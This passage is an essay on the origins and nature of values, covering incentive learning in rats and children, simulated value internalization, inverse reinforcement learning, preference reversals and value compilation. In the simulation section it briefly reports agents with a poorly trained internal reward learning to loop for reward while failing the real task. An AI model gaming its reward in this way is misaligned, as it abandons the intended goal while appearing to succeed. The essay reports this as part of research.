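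### How a light becomes worth having

In *On the origin of the reward function* (2026), Francesco Rigoli, a psychologist at City St George's, University of London, describes mechanisms that researchers have tested more directly. He asks how people acquire new ends, as opposed to new means. He uses "reward function" to mean the worth a person assigns to outcomes when planning, not the rule that trains her. In his example, chocolate is worth 10 and the fridge is worth 0, because she opens the fridge only to get the chocolate. An outcome that gains worth of its own becomes a value in the sense used here.

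Rigoli regards some ends as inborn, including food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. He adds social motives, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and try to help. He also adds curiosity, though he concedes that it may be partly acquired. He thinks people have to learn their other ends from experience.

In his clearest case of such learning, a rat sees a cue that initially means nothing to it, such as a light, and then gets sugar water. Each pairing moves the light's value part of the way towards the sugar's, by the same kind of rule that attached fear to the idea of a spider. After enough pairings, the rat will press a lever that only turns on the light. This doesn't show that the light has become an end in itself, since the rat may be hoping for sugar.

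Parkinson and colleagues (2005) tested that possibility. After the pairings, they gave rats the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill and spoiled the sugar's appeal. The rats still pressed the lever for the light. The rule fits this result, because making the sugar worse doesn't change the light's value until the two are paired again. Rigoli concludes that the rats now wanted the light for its own sake.

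The result is surprising given the salt experiment, in which a change in the rats' bodies immediately changed how attractive a lever was. Rigoli reports a similar contrast within one study (Rescorla, 1980). Animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then that a tone predicted the cue. When the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that something one step from food is partly a means and partly an end, while something two steps away can be entirely an end. Honour is many steps from food, so this would help explain how people can care about it even when they are not hungry. However, Rescorla measured responses triggered by the tone, and Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone.

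The light would fail Sotala's test for an intrinsic value, which requires its appeal to outlast the original reward. If the light keeps coming on without sugar, rats eventually stop working for it. Sotala's test concerns how long the wanting lasts, while the lithium experiment concerns whether the rat wants the light only because it wants sugar now, so a value can pass one test and fail the other. The light may not lose its appeal completely, since responses that animals have lost in one place often return in another, but researchers have not yet looked for this effect when animals work for a cue.

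Selection might favour animals that learn in this way because planning takes a lot of effort. Money, for example, leads to so many good things that it is far easier to want money than to work out each time what it will buy. But people may then keep wanting something after it has stopped being useful.

### Wanting what others want

People also seem to acquire goals by watching one another. In an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), children aged 3 to 5 received a plastic disc for each correct response in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing to get them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance on another task. Rigoli suggests that the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and came to want them too, a process he calls imitative incentive learning.

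He sets aside several better-known studies because their participants could have been learning how to get money or approval. The disc experiment raises a similar doubt. A child who sees others receive discs during a task may take a disc as a sign of having done well, and want it for the approval. To rule this out, experimenters would have to make approval unappealing, as the lithium did with the sugar, and that would be hard to do with four-year-olds.

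Generosity is much more abstract than a disc or a light. Rigoli says nobody has tested whether a concept like "being generous" can become an end through repeated pairing with reward. He suggests that people might generalize from the specific acts that were rewarded. A man who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents may infer that all three show respect for tradition, and then pursue that value in new situations.

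Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, had already modelled this sort of inference with an imaginary Alexander the Great choosing an aim for his life. The table gives the probability, in each of three places, that each aim brings an inborn reward such as admiration.

| Aim | Battlefield | Palace | Public square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
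| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Alexander asks which aim is most probable given that he is rewarded. For an aim $u$ and places $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(u \mid \text{reward}) \propto P(u) \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{reward} \mid c, u).$$

If all the aims and all the places start out equally likely, the rows add up to 2.2, 1.1 and 1.1, so conquest has a probability of 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each. Alexander adopts conquest and pursues it everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would reward him more. The model explains how one abstract aim could be chosen over others, but not why that aim becomes an end in itself, which Rigoli assumes by analogy with simpler cues like the light. It also takes the list of aims as given. A real Alexander would have got the idea of philosophy from other people, so the model needs something like Millidge's account to explain where the aims come from.

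### Serfs and weavers

In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) use the same mechanisms to explain why societies differ. They assume that inborn ends are the same everywhere and that acquired ends vary with experience. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience would come to value obedience. He could also learn from what happened to others, including characters in stories such as *Little Red Riding Hood*, which taught the importance of being shrewd. He would copy other serfs more readily than nobles, who had more prestige but seemed unlike him.

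In this framework, values start to change when the structure of society changes, because people then find that different things lead to reward. Imitation slows the change, since most of the people available to copy still hold the old values. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this happened early in the Industrial Revolution, when some English textile employers embraced innovation while many others kept to the traditional values of the guilds. Imitation could also preserve a taboo long after it has stopped benefiting anyone.

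Rigoli and Lennon's example of the Black Death is less convincing. The plague killed about a third of Europe's population, which made peasants scarce and gave them more bargaining power. Rigoli and Lennon follow historians who think that peasants then came to want freedom, as their revolts suggest. But peasants may have wanted freedom all along and only then had a chance of getting it. They may also have wanted it as a means of keeping more of the harvest. Historians cannot test this with an equivalent of the lithium experiment, which would require making freedom unprofitable and seeing which peasants still revolted.

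### When the caregiver leaves

We would expect a child who behaves well only to please her parents to stop when they are gone. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simulation to show how she might carry on. A learning agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, so a five-step walk there yields 0.175 overall. Without the caregiver, the same walk yields −0.225, so the agent would do better to turn on the spot, which carries no penalty.

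Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave some of the agents a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver was absent, this network's prediction replaced the missing reward:

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1 - P)\,R_i.$$

Here $R_e$ is the penalty for moving, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, $R_i$ is the internal substitute, and $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. Ordinary agents soon stopped reaching the green square, but agents with the internal substitute reached it as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

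The learned value also worked in harder surroundings. Some agents grew up with one obstacle and then spent 6,000 episodes among five, learning only from their internal reward. They did better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and did not differ significantly from agents that still had a caregiver ($p = 0.32$), although with ten runs of each kind the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The internal reward probably transferred well because it only had to detect arrival at the green square, which looks the same however many obstacles surround it. That is easier than finding a route there, which depended on the agent's habits.

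In another version, the caregiver rewarded an agent when a second player reached the green square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. The agent kept helping in new layouts after the caregiver was gone. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward for the original task on only a twelfth of the usual data, agents learned to walk in loops that earned them more and more internal reward while they reached the green square less often.

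The simulation shows that an internal substitute would be enough to sustain a learned value. It doesn't show that children have one, since Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built their agents to care about the caregiver's reward and to switch to the substitute when it stopped. They also point out that if the caregiver in the boulder task had rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, the agent would have come to value moving boulders. A human child can avoid this mistake because an adult can tell her what the boulder was blocking. The simulated agents have no language, so the simulation leaves out the part of learning that Millidge considers most important.

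### What children bring to culture

Nativists, who think much of the mind's structure is inborn, can object that culture is limited in which values it can instill. Societies everywhere condemn murder and theft, and children acquire some attitudes so easily that learning alone may not explain it. In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers describes experiments in which infants about a year old expected people to side with members of their own group against outsiders. He thinks the infants had had little or no chance to learn this. He adds that children and adults are especially quick to pick up negative stereotypes about other groups.

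But Carruthers also sees "immense variation" in norms of dress, food, religion and ritual, and notes that societies can sustain norms as harmful as child sacrifice. He thinks that human nature consists largely of adaptations for learning from a culture, whatever its content. People tend to copy the majority and anyone with prestige. When an adult makes eye contact and then shows a child how to open a box, the child copies even the unnecessary steps. Carruthers also favours the idea of an inborn "norm psychology" that leads people to identify the local rules and to want to follow and enforce them as ends in themselves. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, someone who only pretended to share the rules would probably have given herself away.

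He proposes that norms come to motivate people because beliefs about value directly change what people feel. Placebos relieve pain when patients expect relief, and wine tastes better to people who believe it is expensive. In the same way, a child who comes to believe that lying is bad would start to feel bad about lying.

One of Carruthers's examples is a problem for Millidge and Rigoli. Children who were told that "Squarefaces" are good and "Thinfaces" are bad formed matching attitudes to these invented groups, according to a test of implicit attitudes. Pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect, though it should have if association alone were enough to spread value from one concept to another. Rigoli doubts that verbal instruction is a separate way of acquiring ends, and suggests that it works by linking an outcome to approval or by revealing what the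 speaker wants. His explanation would be more plausible if children dropped the attitude once they stopped caring what the speaker thought. Carruthers would expect them to keep it for as long as they believed what they had been told.

Someone who thinks children learn their values can accept much of what Carruthers says. Shared themes can arise without inborn norms, because people in every society feel pain, own a few things and depend on one another. Nearly everyone will therefore find that violence and theft lead to misery, and the mechanisms in Rigoli and Lennon's framework would turn that experience into similar values in many places. It is harder to explain in this way why infants understand groups so easily, though a one-year-old has already spent months watching who helps whom. Infants who expect people to be loyal also do not necessarily value loyalty.

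Carruthers concedes that his mechanism for turning beliefs into feelings is so general that it may not count as nativist. He still thinks it is an inborn adaptation rather than a by-product of intelligence, because he knows of no evidence that more intelligent people respond more strongly to placebos. Either way, the mechanism doesn't specify which values a child will end up with.

### Other people's heuristics

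Whether learning from culture supports the heuristics-first account depends on whose heuristics count. The man who worked out that he respects tradition built that value from things he was already doing. But a girl can learn the concept of honour from stories before she has any honourable habits for it to summarize. The agents in *Value Internalization* fit the heuristics-first account even less well. Their caregiver's standard came first, and after the caregiver left, they used their copy of it to learn new ways around the obstacles. A value acquired this way is not inborn, but it comes before many of the habits that serve it, so learning from culture offers a third view of how an individual gets values.

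Over many generations, the heuristics may still have come first. On Alexander's ladder, people felt anger at wrongdoers before anyone formed an idea of justice from it. Adults could then teach that idea, so a child can start on the third rung, with a concept her ancestors took centuries to form. She still needs something inborn to make her care about what she hears, as Tooby and colleagues would insist, and Carruthers's norm psychology is one candidate.

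A good test of Pope and Turner's account would be the case of a woman who grew up in a city, first read about wilderness at twenty, and gives money to save a marsh although she has no happy memories of the countryside. They could say that she has learned to support whatever her friends admire, and that past approval explains the donation. That answer would be harder to defend if her friends thought the marsh was a waste of money and she gave anonymously.

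## Whether values exist apart from our descriptions of choices

On one view, a value is a way of describing a person rather than a part inside her, so neither values nor heuristics come first. A woman who gives money anonymously to save a marsh seems to have a value that came from somewhere, perhaps her genes, her habits or the books she read, but other people can observe only that she gives. On this view, saying that she loves wild places means that we can predict her choices well by treating her as someone who is trying to keep such places wild.

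Economists often talk about values as descriptions of choices. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison with a trained billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but does not need it to make excellent shots. A shopper might likewise behave as if she compared values without having any in her head. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this idea into a procedure that doesn't require finding a goal inside the agent. Suppose a mouse goes to whichever side the cheese is on. A researcher guesses that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, works out how a mouse with that aim would move, and measures how well this predicts what the mouse does. The better the prediction, the more goal-directed the mouse is.

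This would be a comfortable view if a person's behaviour settled which description of her was right, but it does not.

### The same choice from opposite values

The proof comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and tries to infer her reward function. By "reward function" they mean what she wants, not the signal that trains her. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into what she does. All her skill, forgetfulness and bias belong to the planner. Together the two produce her policy $\pi$, a rule that gives her action in every situation:

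$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose the hiker can spend each free Saturday in the forest or at the shops, and she always goes to the forest. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit her choices.

| Planner | Reward for forest | Reward for shops | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Forest |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Forest |
| Indifferent: goes to the forest whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Forest |

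In the first row, she loves the forest and knows how to get what she wants. In the second, she dislikes it and reliably gets the opposite of what she wants. In the third, she wants nothing, and the planner contains her whole routine. All three rows fit what she does every Saturday, but a friend who wanted to do her a favour should drive her to the forest if the first is right, keep her away if the second is, and do neither if the third is.

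Watching her for longer doesn't show which version is right. If the forest floods and she goes to a lake instead, the rational version gives the lake a reward of 0.5, the anti-rational version gives it −0.5, and the indifferent version adds a line to the routine. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more watching would add nothing. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy.

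An assistant that knew only her behaviour could therefore do her great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

The idea that someone always gets the opposite of what she wants seems far-fetched, and scientists normally reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

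If the hiker's complete policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, no pair that fits it can be much shorter, because the pair must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The indifferent planner is the policy with a reward of zero, and might take 1,010 bits. Another short pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward. This pair describes her as perfectly rational, which implies that she wanted to leave her map on the bus.

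The description her friends would accept includes her love of wild places, her forgetfulness about maps and her habit of underestimating long walks. If it takes 1,200 bits, a preference for simplicity counts against it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function makes the description only a few bits longer, because it adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the mirror-image claim for any programming language in which such reversals are short to write, but they only conjecture that the sensible description is longer than the useless ones. They support the conjecture by pointing out that a theory of human error would need a lot of detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and change their minds about their own.

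This argument is weaker than it looks, because the policy already includes people's responses to irrelevant numbers. The sensible description adds only a distinction between what a person wants and where she goes wrong, and there may be a short, undiscovered rule for making that distinction. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people have looked for such a rule for thousands of years, which they call indicative but not a proof. Even with a short rule, the problem of the mirror image would remain.

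A similar problem can arise in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No observation could separate the two theories, but this hardly matters, since a physicist can calculate with either. The hiker's friend is in a worse position, because the rival accounts of the hiker predict the same behavior but imply different ways to help her.

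### Adding assumptions about error

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, since they concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. A programmer can build in similar assumptions. The usual one is that people choose better options more often, but not always:

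$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}},$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ and $\beta$, a positive number, represents how reliably the person picks what is best for her. If the hiker goes to the forest on 88 Saturdays out of 100 and $\beta$ is 1, the forest must be worth about 2 more to her than the shops. The anti-rational hiker has disappeared, but only because the formula assumes that $\beta$ is positive.

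The formula treats errors as random, so regular errors are counted as preferences. Suppose she means to go to the forest every Saturday, but on 60 Saturdays out of 100 she oversleeps, misses the bus and ends up at the shops. The formula implies that she prefers the shops. Researchers have dealt with some cases like this by adding specific biases to the model, such as impatience or short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the preferences. This works only to the extent that they include the right biases.

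Advertising raises the same difficulty. If a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a watch, we could say it gave her a new desire or overrode the desires she already had. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their framework can express both descriptions and that both fit her behaviour. They find the second more natural, but that judgement is another normative assumption.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does, and it too must assume some model of how people form those judgements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether people can be led to express preferences in the way the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people. This is a sensible way to reduce misunderstanding if people have definite preferences and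 merely express them badly, but if they have no definite preferences, it may only teach them to give answers that look consistent.

### Looking inside

Another reply is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob could beat her only with four tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been playing as if he had a superb hand. Alice calls, so they will compare cards. Her call is consistent with two desires that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose.

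If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But we would have to know that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represented that, and nothing in a brain has a label. In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards, but as Armstrong and Mindermann note, we would then rely on the many assumptions we already make about other people.

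A brain might also contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function. Hayden and Niv argue for something close to this. They doubt that the brain usually calculates value as many neuroscientists who study economic choice understand it, a single number for the worth of anything, on one scale that covers oranges, cars and free afternoons. They accept that the brain can calculate such numbers when it needs to.

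They point out that valuation is hard and often unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if thirsty, or the car if they have to travel, without working out what either is worth. When two options are nearly equal, a person can pick at random or repeat their last choice. Some people spend so long comparing brands of tuna that their time is worth more than the money they save, which would be odd if the brain routinely measured time and money on the same scale.

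A learner can also choose well without storing what its options are worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning method that adjusts only how strongly the learner tends to take each action might end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner gets as much juice as possible, but these strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

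In one cited experiment, people seem to have learned in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they then chose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to take the one from the losing pair, even though an option that sometimes wins is better than one that sometimes loses. They had apparently learned which option to favour within each pair, not what each was worth.

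The main evidence that values exist apart from our descriptions of choices is that some neurons fire in proportion to how much an animal values an offer, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Hayden and Niv reply that many other things rise and fall with value, including attention and the readiness to act. In the first study to find such neurons, they responded weakly to an option when a better one was available and strongly when the alternative was worse, although later studies found some steadier responses. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together would have to produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried it when they published their paper in 2021.

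Their argument does not show that animals store only tendencies to act. The salt-starved rats must have kept some record of what the lever predicted, since no reward had yet changed their tendency to avoid it. Tooby and colleagues would add that animals need a common scale to weigh one gamble against another. Caring about something also does not require knowing what one would trade for it, so the hiker can love a valley for its own sake and have no idea how many oranges it is worth.

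### Prices made up on the spot

If people did have such numbers in their heads, they should give the same answer however the question was worded. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One of their bets offered a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. On average the two pay almost the same, \$3.95 and \$3.94.

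Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs like this one, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) contradicted that choice by putting a higher price on the riskier one. The researchers thought that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds.

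The students were not playing for money, so they may not have thought very hard. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). Even with real money at stake, in 69 of the 99 cases where students chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the other one. Hayden and Niv report that Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when someone asks, rather than looking them up.

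Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that even an obviously irrelevant number could affect the values people construct. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), they asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then stated the most they would pay, knowing that some of the sales might be real. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of about \$56, compared with about \$16 for the fifth with the lowest.

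Each of those groups had only about eleven people, so the exact gap means little. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. Their digits affected how much they offered but not how they ranked the products. It looks as if they already knew which product they liked better but had no stored dollar value for it, so they came up with a price using a heuristic, such as starting from the last number mentioned.

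### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott drew a different conclusion from experiments like these. His "discovered preference hypothesis" (1996) is that people have stable preferences but have to learn how to act on them. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices settle and reveal what they wanted all along. On this hypothesis, the students' contradictions were mistakes caused by inexperience.

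Some results fit the idea that people discover their preferences through experience. James Cox and David Grether (1996) had people price bets repeatedly in a market, and the usual reversals became much less common after a few rounds. But Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer (2009) found that as the usual reversal faded with market experience, the opposite one appeared, with people putting too high a price on the safer bet. Graham Loomes, Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people's bids drifted towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds, which would make bids converge whether or not anyone had discovered a preference.

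An experimenter can test whether people discover their values or construct them by giving two groups different starting numbers and seeing whether their prices converge with practice. Ariely and colleagues did this with an unpleasant noise, first asking some students whether they would listen to it for 10 cents and others whether they would listen for 50 cents. The 50-cent group continued to demand more than the 10-cent group round after round, although by then both knew what the noise was like. This favours construction, but when Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the experiment, they found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis (2012) also found only very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on the prices people put on ordinary goods.

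People seem to construct some prices, though probably less freely than the keyboard experiment suggests. Practice removes some contradictions while creating others. It is hard to say how much of this applies to values like fairness. A trader soon finds out that she has paid too much, but someone who gives money to save a marsh may never learn whether she gave too much or too little.

### "My values" as something to find out

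People often talk as though they could be mistaken about what they value. A student might say that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer but had really only wanted to please her friends. Her remark makes little sense if her values are whatever she constructs when someone asks. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They propose that the brain treats a person's values as an unknown quantity and keeps a running estimate of them, using reward as evidence, much as it estimates where the person left her keys. Shard theory says that reward strengthens whatever led to it, whereas in their account reward changes what a person believes about her values, and those beliefs guide her plans.

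If that is right, people should reason about their values as they reason about other hidden facts. Suppose the hiker spends her first night alone in a forest and is miserable. One possible cause is that she doesn't value solitude after all, to which she had given a probability of 0.3. Another is that she has a strong inborn fear of the dark, to which she had given 0.4. If either would be enough to make her miserable and nothing else would, the probability that she doesn't value solitude rises to

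$$\frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.52.$$

Then her mother tells her that she was terrified of the dark as a baby. She is now certain of the fear, and it explains her misery, so the probability falls back to 0.3. Statisticians call this explaining away. A learner that only strengthened or weakened habits would have no reason to revise anything after this conversation.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a person's values to an invented object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can notice a scratch on it and correctly predict that the scratch will still be there in the next scene, because the pictures are consistent enough to be summarized as views of one thing. In the same way, a person's values exist to the extent that a single consistent set of values compactly summarizes her rewards. Wentworth and Lorell say that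 this is an empirical claim. If someone's rewards had no such summary, a sceptic who said that she had no values to discover would be right.

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. After the birth of a child, a mother's body may reward her for different things for years, in which case her values have changed. Someone else may believe she wants power, then discover when the time comes that she is too squeamish to hurt anyone to get it. If she would always have felt that way, her values stayed the same and she learned something about them. They treat a rush from a drug as a third case, like a television screen that has turned half blue, where a viewer would attribute the blue to the television and not to the object in the video.

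A commenter objects to the last comparison because some people welcome the drug and say they love it. The rush may be the same for them as for people who think the drug is manipulating them. The two groups differ in whether they like the idea of themselves taking it. So anyone who calls the rush a false reading must already have some view of which rewards count, and that view looks much like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

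Wentworth and Lorell's proposal has an advantage over inferring values from behaviour. An observer who knew that the brain's reward signal was positive when the hiker reached the forest could rule out the possibility that the hiker secretly hates forests. But the observer would have to look inside the brain, identify which signal is the reward, and read it correctly.

Even then, some uncertainty would remain. In the same discussion, they compare values to the temperature of a gas in a simple model, where the speeds of the particles are all there is to observe. Measuring 200 particles, each moving along a single line, would give an estimate of the temperature to within about 10%. Measuring 20,000 would narrow that to about 1%, but the uncertainty would never reach zero. They argue that temperature is still a useful idea, and that values could be too. The comparison assumes that further evidence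 narrows the estimate. Two people who start with different guesses about a gas will agree more closely as they take more measurements, but nobody has shown that a person's guesses about her own values settle down like this, and they might keep changing.

Another commenter asked whether evolution was the "author" of human values, as J. K. Rowling is of Harry Potter. The reply was that the character in Rowling's head can differ from the one in the books, and that a person's values are what evolution wrote into that person's rewards, whatever it might be said to have intended. This account therefore needs inborn machinery for producing rewards, as the specification-first account does. But on this account, values are a pattern in the rewards the machinery produces over a lifetime, and nobody specified that pattern in advance.

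### A value spread across the whole mind

Armstrong and Mindermann separate a person's wants from her means of satisfying them, and Wentworth and Lorell include a separate estimate of her wants. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, doubts that anyone could separate a human value from the rest of the mind. He calls human values "diasystemic", meaning that a value consists of aspects of many of the mind's other parts.

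Someone notices her friend across a crowded street more readily than she would notice an acquaintance. She knows which jokes he likes, and she is better at some things when he is there. If they drift apart, any of these can revive the friendship, as when she happens to spot him, or starts a crossword and misses his help. Benson-Tilsen asks what would be left if she lost everything she knew about him. She might feel a moment of warmth on seeing him, but it would probably fade without shared habits to draw her back.

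Benson-Tilsen goes further, using the example of a person who likes blueberries. She picks one up using her hands and her eyes, which have become quick to spot that particular blue. He argues that her hands and eyes do more than serve a liking located deeper in the brain, because she can't like blueberries without knowing what they are, and she learned that by looking at them and handling them. In his view, her hands, or something else that did the same job, are part of what makes it true that she values blueberries.

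This seems to confuse what a value needs with what it consists of. A person who loses the use of her hands can still like blueberries, although she might never have come to like them without hands. The friendship is a better example, because its habits keep supporting the affection long after it began. Some other wants seem much less spread out. The rats' craving for salt, for example, changed the appeal of only one lever.

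Benson-Tilsen offers a counterexample of his own. Someone who values parliamentary government may want a parliament to settle questions nobody has thought of yet. This value isn't made of all the things it applies to, just as a table can support many objects without being part of them. He also claims only that human minds don't currently keep their values separate from their skills and knowledge, and leaves open whether a more neatly designed mind could.

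If he is right about friendship, much of what observers would assign to a person's planner also belongs to what she cares about, which would help explain why they struggle to divide her into a planner and a reward function. It would also be harder to say whether the habits or the affection came first in a friendship of twenty years, because each has restored the other many times. He does allow that a person could make such a value more compact by writing down that a certain man is a good friend and keeping the note in a place she trusts. If she later forgot him, she could learn from the note whom to care about, but she would have to learn his jokes again.

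## Compression: do principles generate habits or summarise them?

A note saying that a man is a good friend is far shorter than the twenty years of habits it summarises. Many values can be stated this briefly, and people can easily mistake the short statement for the source of the habits. If "wild places deserve protection" covers nearly everything the hiker does about forests and marshes, the principle may have come first and produced her habits, or she may have formed the habits first and later found a principle to fit them.

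### A thousand habits

Suppose she has 1,000 yes-or-no habits, such as whether she stops at a pond, takes a side path or signs a petition against a quarry. One bit records one yes or no, so a table of them all takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a principle 40 bits long gives the right answer in 970 cases, and she lists the other 30 as exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one habit among 1,000, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. She doesn't need to record the answer as well, since it is always the opposite of what the principle implies. The full description takes

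$$40 + 30 \times 10 = 340 \text{ bits},$$

which saves 660. With 96 exceptions it would save nothing.

She could have acquired this table in two ways. In one history, her father taught her the principle when she was six, she applied it everywhere, and bad experiences with leeches and flooded tents later reversed 30 of her answers. In the other, she picked up each habit separately, through picnics and praise, and at thirty she noticed that one principle fitted 970 of them. The table is the same either way, so its shortest description is too. In symbols, the shortest description of a table $T$ has length

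$$L(T) = \min_P\,[\,L(P) + L(T \mid P)\,],$$

where $L(P)$ is the length of a principle $P$ and $L(T \mid P)$ is the length of the list of exceptions to it. Nothing in the formula depends on when she learned the principle, or even on whether she has ever thought of it. Compression alone therefore can't settle which came first.

The short description does show that the habits have something in common. Of the $2^{1000}$ possible tables, fewer than $2^{341}$ have descriptions of 340 bits or less, so if she had tossed a coin for each habit, the chance of saving at least 660 bits would be below 1 in $2^{659}$. But the common factor need not be a principle in her mind. An inborn attraction to water could produce the same regularity, and so could the countryside, if the places with ponds also have the shade and the birds. Changing her mind would be more informative. If an argument persuaded her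 to give up the principle and her habits changed as well, the principle must have been maintaining them by then, though she might still have derived it from them years before.

The figure of 40 bits also excludes the definitions of her concepts. "Wild, and with water" is short only for someone who already knows what "wild" means. Anyone else would first need a definition, which might be longer than the table.

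### Working out what a habit is for

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes how an agent, human or artificial, might get from the table to the principle, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. The agent begins with heuristics that together earn perhaps half of the available reward. Training then adds a general-purpose planner, which searches for actions that would bring about a desired state of the world.

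The planner needs a goal, but the agent may have no concept of what training or evolution selected it for, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. A planner that pursued that goal directly would also ignore the heuristics' knowledge of how to act, because the agent has never put that knowledge into words. Ruthenis assumes that training makes only small changes that immediately improve the agent, so training would never introduce such a planner if doing so first made the agent worse.

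The agent studies its own habits. In Ruthenis's example, someone camping in a strange forest hears crunching in the dark and is suddenly on guard without knowing why. Afterwards she thinks back over the noise, the night and the animal that then appeared, and concludes that her alarm protects her from ambush. She can also imagine other situations and notice how she reacts. Once she has the goal of not being ambushed, she can plan for it by camping away from waterfalls that would drown out footsteps, watching for movement in the grass, and teaching her child to do the same. Ruthenis suspects that people do all of this consciously.

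The agent then merges its goals. If two of them both help it control some further thing, it guesses that this further thing was the point and starts to pursue it directly. A vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows might conclude that he really valued objects that signal high status. He would then stop caring about the cars and pillows for their own sake and happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

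Some goals share no common purpose. A person's taste in fruit has nothing to do with her views on commas, so she keeps both. When two goals conflict, she usually acts on the stronger one. If she never acts on the other, she can work out what purposes it served and look for another way to serve them. For example, a smoker who keeps putting his health first might decide that he smoked to relax and feel cool, and buy a stylish fidget toy instead.

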